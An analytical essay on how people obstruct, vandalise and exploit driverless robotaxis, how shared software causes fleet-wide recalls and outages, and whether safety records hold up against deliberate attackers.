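Researchers devised almost all of the attacks on sensors and software described so far. People trying to stop or damage driverless cars on public roads have mostly used traffic cones, eggs, fireworks and their own bodies. In many of these cases, the car apparently detected the cone or person correctly and stayed where it was, as its designers intended.

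### Cones and eggs

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel disabled dozens of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that the car flashes its lights and stays put until somebody removes the cone. The group objected to companies testing their cars on the city's streets. It began its protest ahead of a state regulator's vote on letting both companies expand, which passed three to one in August.

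Publicity was a large part of the group's aim. One organiser said a common traffic cone disabling such an expensive car made a funny image. The group said it stopped only empty cars, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, while Waymo called the protests vandalism. Mission Local reported that on one night in July the group took 45 minutes to stop one car from each company in the middle of a street. Its members knew from experience that company crews could arrive within about ten minutes.

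NPR, whose report KQED republished, asked both companies why a cone has this effect, but neither answered. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that it can't pass. This is a sensible precaution, since road crews use cones to keep traffic away from trenches and workers. But a cone on the bonnet is a serious problem only for a car with no driver, because a human driver would get out, remove it and drive on.

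Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026, and by late November it had linked one man to about 30 incidents there. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that he stopped his Toyota in front of the robotaxis, set cones around them and threw eggs. The police have not named him. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that his car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for a rival service. That suggests a commercial grudge, though his motive is unknown.

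Waymo reported seven of the Denver egging incidents to the police and asked for charges. A deputy district attorney replied that this was a civil matter, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. A spokesman for the district attorney's office said there was no crime without damage. The office later began collecting evidence of damage. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the case was still open on 3 December.

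The sources disagree about the cleaning cost, which the prosecutors' decision depended on. Jalopnik reports about $2,000 for all the cleaning so far, while Cuthbertson reports $800 to $2,000 per car, which would be as much as $60,000 over 30 incidents. These figures exclude the fares Waymo lost while the cars were out of service.

The police have photographs and video of the man, so this case, unlike the Florida stop-sign prosecution, has not stalled for lack of evidence. A robotaxi's recordings of its attackers deter people only if prosecutors treat the attacks as crimes.

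### People who block the car

A person can hold a driverless car in place without a cone. Griffith reported in the New York Times in March 2026 that a man had attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers in San Francisco that January. The man crossed in front of the car, turned back and began punching the windows. He tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot.

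The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Support staff said that Waymo would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be all right with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. Police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supports Fulop's account.

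Other passengers have had similar experiences. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and harassed the passenger, Amina Green. In Los Angeles, five men on electric bicycles surrounded the car carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. Another man in San Francisco effectively disabled a stopped car with passengers inside by trying to cover its sensors.

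Waymo called the January attack a "rare occurrence". The company gave 15 million rides in 2025, so even 150 such attacks in a year would amount to one per 100,000 rides. Griffith's report does not give the actual number of attacks, and passengers have no other obvious way to judge the risk.

Waymo's software also prevents passengers from climbing into the driver's seat and taking over. This left Fulop's group with no way to escape, but it also protects the car from theft. LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024) describes a man who got into the driver's seat of a Waymo after it had dropped off a passenger, but couldn't work the controls. A Waymo employee told him over the car's speakers to get out, then called the police, who arrested him.

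### Fifty bookings on one street

One prank targeted the booking system rather than a car. In July 2025, Riley Walz, a San Francisco software engineer, gathered 50 people on a long dead-end street at dusk, and they all ordered a Waymo at once. None of them got in. SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street in pranksters DDoS attack* (2025) reports that each paid a $5 no-show fee, or $250 in total.

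Waymo eventually stopped offering rides within two blocks until the next morning. Walz thought Waymo had handled the prank well and that the result was probably much like the end of a big concert. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*, compares the prank to a denial-of-service attack, where someone floods a system with requests until it can't serve anyone else. The comparison is fair. Such a prank is hard to prevent because each booking looks ordinary, and a company that refused sudden bursts of demand would also strand people leaving a concert. Limiting how many cars can enter one street at a time would at least keep the queue short.

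Human taxi drivers can also answer false bookings, but a driver who saw a street full of waiting taxis might turn round.

### Smashed sensors and fires

Some attackers damage or destroy the car. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco surrounded an empty Waymo and set it on fire by throwing a firework inside. Prosecutors later charged a teenager, according to Gizmodo's *Cops say 14 year old kid torched Waymo self driving car*. People set fire to several more Waymos during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. In July 2026, a man stood on a Waymo at a busy Hollywood junction and tore parts off it while traffic waited, according to International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo, Halting Traffic*.

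A few people may account for many of the incidents. The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) charged one man with vandalising Waymo cars 17 times in three days. The cars' cameras recorded the incidents, and he pleaded not guilty. In August 2025, the same office charged another man over four incidents. According to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*, the allegations include putting a cone on one car's sensors, breaking the roof sensor of another and caving in the windscreen of a third with a passenger inside. He was already awaiting trial in another case involving damage to a Waymo.

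People also smash and burn ordinary parked cars, so this violence does not depend on a weakness in driving software. However, a driver who saw a hostile crowd forming might leave before it closed in, while a driverless car that stops for the first few people gives the rest time to arrive.

### Why people can exploit a cautious car

Anyone who knows that a car will always yield can hold it in place with a cone or their own body. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) analysed this problem using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In his version, a pedestrian and a car meet at a crossing. The payoffs below are illustrative and do not come from his article. Higher numbers are better, and −1 stands for a short delay.

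| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian 0, car −1 | Pedestrian −1,000, car −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian −1, car −1 | Pedestrian −1, car 0 |

Each would like the other to give way, but a collision is worse for both than any delay. The pedestrian's choice therefore depends on $p$, the chance that the car will fail to stop. Waiting always costs 1, and crossing costs $1000p$ on average, so the pedestrian should cross when

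$$1000p < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < 0.001$$

If one human driver in 100 is too drunk, distracted or stubborn to stop, the pedestrian waits because crossing carries an average loss of 10. That loss falls to 0.01 if a driverless car fails to stop only once in 100,000 times, so the pedestrian crosses. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* reports the same pattern in Millard-Ball's own analysis, where the pedestrian gave way to a human driver but not to a driverless car.

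Pedestrians have an advantage over driverless cars because the cars are designed to avoid hitting them. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that a good way to win at chicken is to refuse to swerve under any circumstances, which a law-abiding car can't do. He expected pedestrians in dense cities to cross wherever they liked and slow the cars down. Nothing on that scale has happened yet, but most cars in those cities still have human drivers, so pedestrians can't assume that an approaching car will stop.

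Millard-Ball wrote about people who want to cross the road and who let the car go after a few seconds. A hostile person may instead want to delay the car for as long as possible. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes fences and fines as one way a city might respond to emboldened pedestrians. Those measures might work on someone in a hurry, but they would do less to stop a man who is willing to punch a stranger's car window.

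Experiments support the prediction that people will take advantage of a driverless car that always yields. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played an online game in which they met a virtual driverless car at a one-lane bridge 20 times and earned more for crossing quickly. In one group the car always backed off to avoid a collision, and 16 of the 18 players took advantage of this at least once when the car had the right of way. Most of them kept doing it, even though only 32 per cent of the group called their own driving fair.

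In the other group, the car responded to bullying by blocking the bridge for 18 seconds in the next round, which cost the player most of that round's pay. Most players who had bullied the car stopped after a few rounds. The car also sounded its horn at them, so the penalty may not be the only reason they stopped. The penalty would be hard to use on a real street, because the car would have to recognise the same person later and blocking the road would delay everyone behind it.

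Another remedy is a car that doesn't always yield. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models an encounter as a series of small decisions. At each step, the car and the pedestrian both choose whether to slow down, and each becomes more likely to do so as they get closer. But neither is ever certain to yield, so the pedestrian can't rely on the car to stop.

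Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this with a real one-seat vehicle and 27 volunteers, who each crossed in front of it 20 times. The vehicle passed first in 43 per cent of the cases where it and the pedestrian were on course to meet. A vehicle that always yielded would pass first only if the pedestrian let it.

The vehicle moved at less than half a mile an hour, and a person on board could cut its power. The volunteers behaved as if a collision would delay them by only three seconds, so the result is weak evidence of how people would treat a car at normal speed. In three crossings, the person on board had to make an emergency stop. Those volunteers said they had been testing that person on purpose and would have been less aggressive if no one had been there to stop the vehicle.

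This approach probably would not have helped Fulop. A man who wants to trap a car can stand still in front of it, and the threat of being hit will move him only if the car might actually hit him, or at least come uncomfortably close.

### Harmless objects that stop the software

Caution can also stop a car when nobody is near it. *Too Afraid to Drive* describes a program that a team led by Ziwen Wan built to find such cases in planning software. The program tests the planner against rules that any sensible driver would follow, such as not abandoning a journey because of an object lying off the road. It moves ordinary objects around in recorded scenes and keeps the changes that bring the planner closer to breaking a rule.

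Researchers found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. They blamed one flaw on a probable programming error and the other eight on excessive caution.

One of the flaws shows how this happens. The planner adds a safety margin $b$ to the edge of every object it detects. If there are objects on both sides, with a gap of width $g$ between them, it treats the lane as blocked when

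$$g - 2b < w$$

where $w$ is the width of the car. With a large enough $b$, the planner can refuse a gap that the car would fit through easily. Reducing $b$ would fix this, but the car would then pass closer to cyclists and open doors. The researchers suggest a margin that shrinks as the car slows down, though they left the details to later work.

They also drove a real car past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin, then ran Autoware's software on the sensor recordings. The software detected both objects correctly and, in every frame, output a decision to stop. A person was driving, so the car did not act on that decision.

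These findings concern Apollo and Autoware, which are open-source programs, not Waymo's or Cruise's own software. The paper does cite a passenger's video of a Waymo held up for more than ten minutes by cones that were not blocking its way. Remote staff intervened twice and made things worse. Because the car's display showed the scene correctly, the researchers suspect that the planner was at fault, but they could not confirm this.

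### Whether the car should drive off

Griffith points out that a taxi driver in Fulop's position would have driven away. Waymo's refusal to do so protects the person outside, because a car that pushes past someone can kill them. The software would also have to distinguish a hostile stranger banging on the window from one who might be warning the passengers about a fire or asking for help after a crash. In the 2023 Cruise crash, most of the dragging happened because the car moved when it should have stayed still.

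The policy is harder to defend if the attacker can get in. Fulop thought the attacker would have broken a window if he had kept hitting the same one. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the policy changed. SFist asked whether the car should have tried to get away even at the risk of hitting someone. There may be safer options, such as reversing when the road behind is clear, but their value depends on how often attackers leave the car a way out.

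Some passengers who have been through this still prefer to have no driver. Sorman-Nilsson said he felt safe during the attack in Los Angeles. He thought a human driver might have panicked, made the confrontation worse or told him to hand over his wallet, and he was reassured that the car's cameras were recording the men. Green felt like "a sitting duck", but she still considered Waymo safer than ride-hailing services, where drivers had watched videos at the wheel or made her uncomfortable. A passenger whose car the Denver man pelted with eggs was more shocked than scared. These are only a few people's opinions, but they point to a benefit that crash rates don't measure, which is that passengers in a driverless car face no risk from a driver.

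California requires companies to plan for hostile people. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) sets out what a company must explain in its passenger safety plan before it can charge for driverless rides. The requirements include:

- how it will respond to unsafe situations inside and outside the car, such as hostile individuals
- how passengers can contact the company during a ride and get a timely and complete response
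- how it will teach passengers about safety procedures
- how these measures will work for passengers with disabilities

Commission staff approved Waymo's updated plan in August 2026. It includes a prompt on the car's screen for passengers who urgently need help, and a way for support staff to arrange another car when something interrupts a trip. The commission's list of additions does not include a way to make the car leave when someone threatens the passengers. Staff checked that the plan covered the required subjects, but their approval does not show how well the plan would work during an attack.

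### Crafted attacks on public roads

In the hostile acts described here, people came closest to attacking a car's perception when they covered or broke its sensors, which blinds the car but does not feed it false data. None of the acts involved an altered sign, a false lidar return or a forged satellite signal. This fits the sceptics' prediction that attackers will choose the easiest method.

Incident reports show that people interfere with driverless cars in crude ways, but they are weaker evidence that nobody uses attacks designed to fool the software. A man throwing eggs is easy to notice, and a car with a cone on its bonnet needs a crew to free it. If stickers that looked like graffiti made a car miss a stop sign, witnesses would probably blame the software. The company might find the cause in its recordings but never publish it.

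Suppose that people recognise and report a share $r$ of all crafted attacks. By the same reasoning as for fatal crashes, a complete absence of reports would still be compatible with up to about

$$N = \frac{3}{r}$$

attacks. If people reported one in ten, there could have been 30, and if they reported one in 100, there could have been 300.

The attackers' motives are a better reason to expect more attacks with cones than with stickers. Safe Street Rebel wanted people to see the stopped cars, and the man who attacked Fulop's car made no attempt to hide, so neither needed a subtle method. Someone who wanted to cause a crash without being noticed might choose differently, and these cases are little help in predicting what that person would do.

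## Whether shared software and common blind spots put whole fleets at risk

A person with a traffic cone can stop one driverless car at a time, but a software mistake can affect every car that runs the same software. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event makes many vehicles fail at once.

Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately. A driver in Phoenix who misjudges a gap has no effect on a driver in Austin. Their errors are not completely independent, because ice, fog and New Year's Eve raise the risk for thousands of drivers together, but nothing makes every driver in a city forget the same traffic rule at once.

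### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose 1,000 cars each have a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down in traffic on a given day. On average, one car a day breaks down, however similar the cars are. The table compares a fleet whose cars fail independently with one whose cars are so alike that they always fail together.

| | 1,000 independent cars | 1,000 identical cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
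| Chance of a day with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of five or more failures in a day | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in a day | Practically zero | 0.1%, or about once in three years |

The identical fleet has far more perfect days, and then one day on which every car stops. Real fleets lie between these extremes. If $n$ cars each fail with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number that fail is

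$$\sigma = \sqrt{np(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]}$$

$\sigma$ is about 1 if the cars fail independently ($\rho = 0$) and about 32 if they always fail together ($\rho = 1$). A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between two cars, but it raises $\sigma$ to 3.3 because 1,000 cars make almost 500,000 pairs.

Cars with the same software share its faults, but they drive in different places. A fault in how the software handles floods does not affect a car on a dry road. Many cars fail together only when they share both the fault and the situation that triggers it, such as a storm or a closed lane on a busy route.

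The timing of failures matters most when they make each other worse. A city can tow away one stalled taxi a day without much trouble, but 1,000 stalled in one evening could block ambulances. If each failure were a separate minor crash, the total harm over ten years would be about the same whether the failures were spread out or happened all at once.

Shared faults also limit what a crash rate can show. Each software release could introduce a fleet-wide fault, so the number of releases matters as well as the number of miles. By the rule used earlier for fatal crashes, even after 100 releases without such a fault, the chance of one in the next release could still be 3 per cent.

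### Four faults that every car shared

US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify NHTSA, even if it has already fixed the defect. For Waymo, which owns all its cars, a recall usually means a software update or a new limit on where the cars may drive. In its filings on school buses, flooded roads and freeway roadworks, the company estimated that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

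In the United States, traffic has to wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign for children getting on or off. Waymo's software had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this problem before. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars and knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

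NHTSA opened its investigation that October on the basis of a single incident in Georgia. It reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. One careless human driver would not justify the same conclusion about other drivers.

The second fault involved deep water. In April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross but slowed the car instead of stopping it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars. Waymo had no full repair when it filed the recall, so it kept its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

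The third fault sent cars into freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in the spring of 2026:

- one in Phoenix on 11 April and five more there on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp
- seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, in which cars drove between the cones that closed a lane

According to the filing, the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that his car sped up past construction signs and lights and that police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

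Twelve of the 13 cases happened on two days. If each had fallen on a random day between 11 April and 18 May, the chance of seven on any one day would be about one in two million. The cars were evidently reacting in the same way to the same or similar roadworks. This is common-cause failure on a small scale, and it could have been larger if more of the fleet had been on those freeways.

Waymo updated all the affected cars by 29 June. But eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November, which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these 11 incidents.

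The fourth fault did lead to a collision. On 8 May 2026, police were directing traffic by hand at a junction. According to Waymo's filing, as described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report that probably describes the same crash, in Austin, at 8 miles an hour with no reported injuries.

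A person would have remembered the officer's signal. The consumer cars described earlier keep a road sign in memory after it leaves their view, but an officer's signal is harder to store because it has no fixed end. A car may drive into traffic if it drops the signal too soon, or block the junction if it keeps the signal after the officer has walked away.

The cars detected the school bus, the water and the officer, but then made errors in prediction, planning or memory. Waymo names a failure to recognise the scene as a possible cause only in the freeway cases. Better cameras or another lidar would therefore have done little to prevent most of these faults.

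### California's freeway ban

In early November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass police who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. Footage showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

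From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a DMV spokesman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering roadworks where people were working. He said the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed those in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

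Waymo replied that the US 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. The DMV's order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept after 13 cases in the spring and 11 in the autumn, several involving more than one car on the same day.

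The lack of injuries is a better argument, but a limited one. Freeway workers often stand close to moving traffic, and 24 known cases are too few to rule out a serious danger. Even if one in ten such incursions hurt somebody, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of no injuries in 24 cases. Waymo's strong crash record on city streets doesn't help much here, because its published comparison leaves out freeways.

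### What public failures tell an attacker

A public failure can save an attacker some research. A weakness in one human driver reveals nothing about the next, but a filing that covers a whole fleet confirms that every car had the same weakness, even to an attacker without access to the software.

Omissions in the filings make them less useful to an attacker. They describe the kind of scene and what the cars did, but not the exact conditions that produced the error. They also omit how often the cars handled similar scenes correctly. If Waymo's cars handled thousands of other lane closures correctly, a scene that resembled one of the 13 cases would probably have no effect. By the time a filing appears, the company has usually updated the cars or kept them away from such scenes.

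That last protection depends on the repair working. If a car still makes the same error after an update, the public record shows that the weakness is real and persistent. Recalls should still be public, because passengers, road crews and police need to know about the danger, and regulators need outside reports to check whether a repair worked. It is safer for a company to restrict its cars until it has tested the repair against many variations of the failure, including some that a hostile person might arrange.

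The recalls support the view that machine perception and planning have weaknesses that people don't share, but none includes a report of anyone trying to exploit those weaknesses by deceiving a car.

### When the lights or the network fail

A fleet can also fail because its cars depend on the same outside system. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymos stopped in place or pulled over with hazard lights on, blocking some junctions, and the company suspended service until the next evening (Nusca, 2025, *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout*). HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually and that one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes.

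Waymo said that its software treats a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm what it should do, and the blackout led to so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer.

A rough calculation shows how quickly such a queue can grow. If $N$ cars ask for help at the same moment, each request takes $s$ seconds, and $m$ people are answering, the last car waits about

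$$t = \frac{Ns}{m}$$

Staffing that easily handles independent requests for help can be far too low when one event makes many cars ask at once. Suppose 70 people are on duty, as Waymo had worldwide in February 2026, and each request takes 30 seconds. If 1,000 cars each asked for help once an hour at random times, only about eight of the 70 people would be busy on average. If all 1,000 cars asked at once, the last would wait about seven minutes. A car that met another dark signal a few streets later could join the queue again.

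On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

One of them, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated ring road. In Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Lu says he called customer service repeatedly and nobody answered. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Wang reports no injuries, though videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars.

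Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than suffered a fault in the driving software. The police had not finished investigating, so this is an informed guess. In either case, a Level 4 car should be able to reach a safe place by itself, as Zhu also said. Stopping in the lane may be a reasonable last resort for one car, but when 100 cars do it in one evening, they create a hazard for the whole city.

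The outage also affected companies whose cars had kept working. By late April, China had suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped firms from adding driverless cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). A company can therefore lose business because of a competitor's failure, even if it prevents such failures in its own fleet.

### Breaking into many cars at once

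The faults so far were accidents, but an intruder who reached the right computer might affect many cars on purpose. In the best-known demonstration, in 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, and cut its power from miles away. In a separate low-speed demonstration, they disabled its brakes.

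The researchers had attacked one car, but many others had the same connected entertainment system, so Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. The mobile network operator blocked the route the researchers had used, and owners could install the repair from a USB stick or have a dealer do it. A company that runs driverless cars can repair them much faster.

Later research has found flaws in the online services that carmakers run for their customers. In 2024, Sam Curry and colleagues reported flaws in Kia's web services that would have let an outsider locate, unlock and start millions of cars. In 2025, Curry and Shubham Shah reported a similar flaw in Subaru's service that also exposed a year of location history. Both companies fixed the flaws before the researchers published. The findings show that one company's website can be a common point of failure for a very large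 number of cars. None of the flaws gave control of the steering or brakes, so they are evidence of risks to privacy and property more than of a way to cause mass crashes.

No operator of a driverless fleet appears to have confirmed that an outsider broke in and took control of its cars. The Wuhan police described a system failure, and nothing public suggests an intrusion. An operator might have reasons not to disclose an intrusion, though it would be hard to hide one that stopped or crashed many cars.

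The most valuable target would be the system that sends out updates, because every car accepts software from it. Makers can protect it with digital signatures, which let a car reject software that did not come from the company. Signatures don't help if someone steals the signing key or an employee approves a malicious release. Sending each release to a small part of the fleet first would limit the damage if staff noticed the problem before the rest of the cars received it.

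### One update for every car

Shared software can spread a repair as well as a fault, and faster than a million human drivers could be taught to avoid the same mistake. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with gates, chains and similar barriers. The company began sending out an update in November 2024 and had installed it on all 1,212 affected cars by late December, months before it filed the recall, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. None of the four faults described above involved a gate or chain, which suggests that the repair worked.

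The later recalls are a harder test of this argument. The table shows how long Waymo took to update every car and what happened next.

| Fault | First case in the filing | Update on every car | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | More violations |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Limits on driving the same day, with a full repair still to come | A pause in Georgia and Texas in May, after cars entered flooded streets |
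| Freeway roadworks | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 11 more closed-lane cases |
| Officers' hand signals | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | Too early to judge |

The school-bus update took 12 days to send out and the freeway update took 13. Finding the cause, writing a repair and testing it took longer, and two of the repairs did not stop the failures.

Waymo said its November 2025 update made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, but Austin's school district reported five more violations that month after the update (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in all (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

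The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had repaired. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Human drivers in five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

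The update could not have corrected the assistant's answer. A more cautious design might require the car to keep waiting while its cameras still show flashing lights, whatever the assistant says. That would prevent this error, but it would also make it harder for staff to help a car that had mistaken another flashing vehicle for a school bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing 2,895 cars to determine whether the school-bus repair was adequate, because most of the reported incidents happened after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging even after allowing for the summer holidays, and it suggests that repeated updates can eventually work. But a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation, so the number of citations is only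 a minimum for the number of violations.

The freeway repair is harder to defend, because Waymo had 13 cases in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. The rate per mile may still have fallen, since the company had added freeway service in Miami and Austin, but it doesn't publish the freeway mileage needed to check. Lane closures also vary more than gates or chains. They may involve signs on a ramp, a row of cones or a moving line of police cars, and an update that handles one arrangement may miss another.

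Testing a release on part of the fleet first would catch only the more common faults. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations came over about seven weeks, when its cars were driving roughly two million miles a week, so there was about one per 1.2 million miles. If 5 per cent of the fleet had tried the faulty release for four weeks, those cars would have driven 400,000 miles, and the chance of at least one citation would have been

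$$1 - e^{-400{,}000/1{,}200{,}000} \approx 28\%$$

The test would probably have missed the fault. A longer test would catch more faults, but it would delay useful repairs to the rest of the fleet. Simulation can help by showing the new software thousands of school buses in a day, if engineers have thought to include the right situations.

Another safeguard is to avoid relying on one program for everything. A separate checking program written by a different team could stop the car when the main software makes a mistake, as long as the two do not share a blind spot. If several companies with different software operated in one city, their robotaxis would also be less likely to all fail together, although a power cut or a mobile network failure could still affect them all.

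An operator can keep its cars out of situations they can't handle sooner than it can repair the underlying fault. Waymo did this with fast roads at risk of flooding and later with all freeways. These limits make the service less useful. They also depend on software that every car shares, as the routing error behind the US 101 crash showed.

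## Whether a safety record earned without attackers still holds when there are some

A fleet's crash rate reflects the situations its cars have happened to meet on the road, but an attacker can choose the situation, including one the cars have hardly ever met.

Suppose a driverless car has a serious crash half the time it meets a certain kind of scene, and the scene occurs by chance once in 100 million miles. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the scene would probably have caused only one or two serious crashes, too few for anyone to notice a pattern. At Waymo's 4 million miles a week, or 208 million a year, it would cause about one a year. But if somebody learned to stage the scene and did so every day, the same software would have about 180 serious crashes a year.

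If a scene $s$ occurs $f(s)$ times per million miles and leads to a serious crash with probability $h(s)$, the fleet's rate of serious crashes is

$$R = \sum_s f(s)\,h(s)$$

More miles give a better estimate of $R$ as long as the frequencies $f(s)$ stay roughly the same. That is a fair assumption for random failures, since fog doesn't become more common because a car handles it badly. But an attacker looks for scenes where $h(s)$ is high and makes them more frequent.

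Hostile acts can have a measurable rate when many people commit them. Insurers price car theft from past claims, although every theft is deliberate. But hostile acts against driverless cars are still few enough that one person can change the rate. Waymo links one man to about 30 incidents in Denver, so the city's rate would fall sharply if he stopped. A method that nobody has used on a public road has no past rate.

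Security analysts often define risk as the likelihood of an attack multiplied by its impact. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), two researchers at the European Commission, explain that analysts seldom have the measurements or test data to calculate this. One substitute is to judge how feasible an attack is, which Hamon and Junklewitz do by considering whether someone could reproduce it from a published description or code and whether it would work in real conditions. Their example is a patch that makes software misread a traffic sign. Research code is often too immature to use without changes, which makes an attack harder to copy, but a better published version could change that. Feasibility is also a poor guide to how often attacks happen, since people rarely drop objects from bridges even though it is easy to do.

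### A break-even estimate

Even without a rate of attacks, one can calculate how many it would take to cancel the safety gain. Waymo's cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than its human benchmark over 271.3 million miles:

$$\frac{55}{271.3} \approx 0.203 \text{ per million miles}, \qquad 0.203 \times 4 \times 52 \approx 42 \text{ per year}$$

Attacks would therefore have to cause about 42 extra serious-injury crashes a year. That is close to Waymo's earlier estimate that it was preventing one such crash about every eight days, or 46 a year.

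Only attacks that exploit weaknesses of the machine count towards the 42, because other attacks would have hurt the people in any car.

The break-even figure depends more on the choice of human benchmark than on the uncertainty that comes from Waymo's small number of serious crashes. By the usual statistical method, a count of three is compatible with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, which would put the break-even figure between 38 and 44 a year. If the human benchmark were half as high, Waymo would have avoided 26 serious crashes instead of 55, and the break-even figure would be 20 a year.

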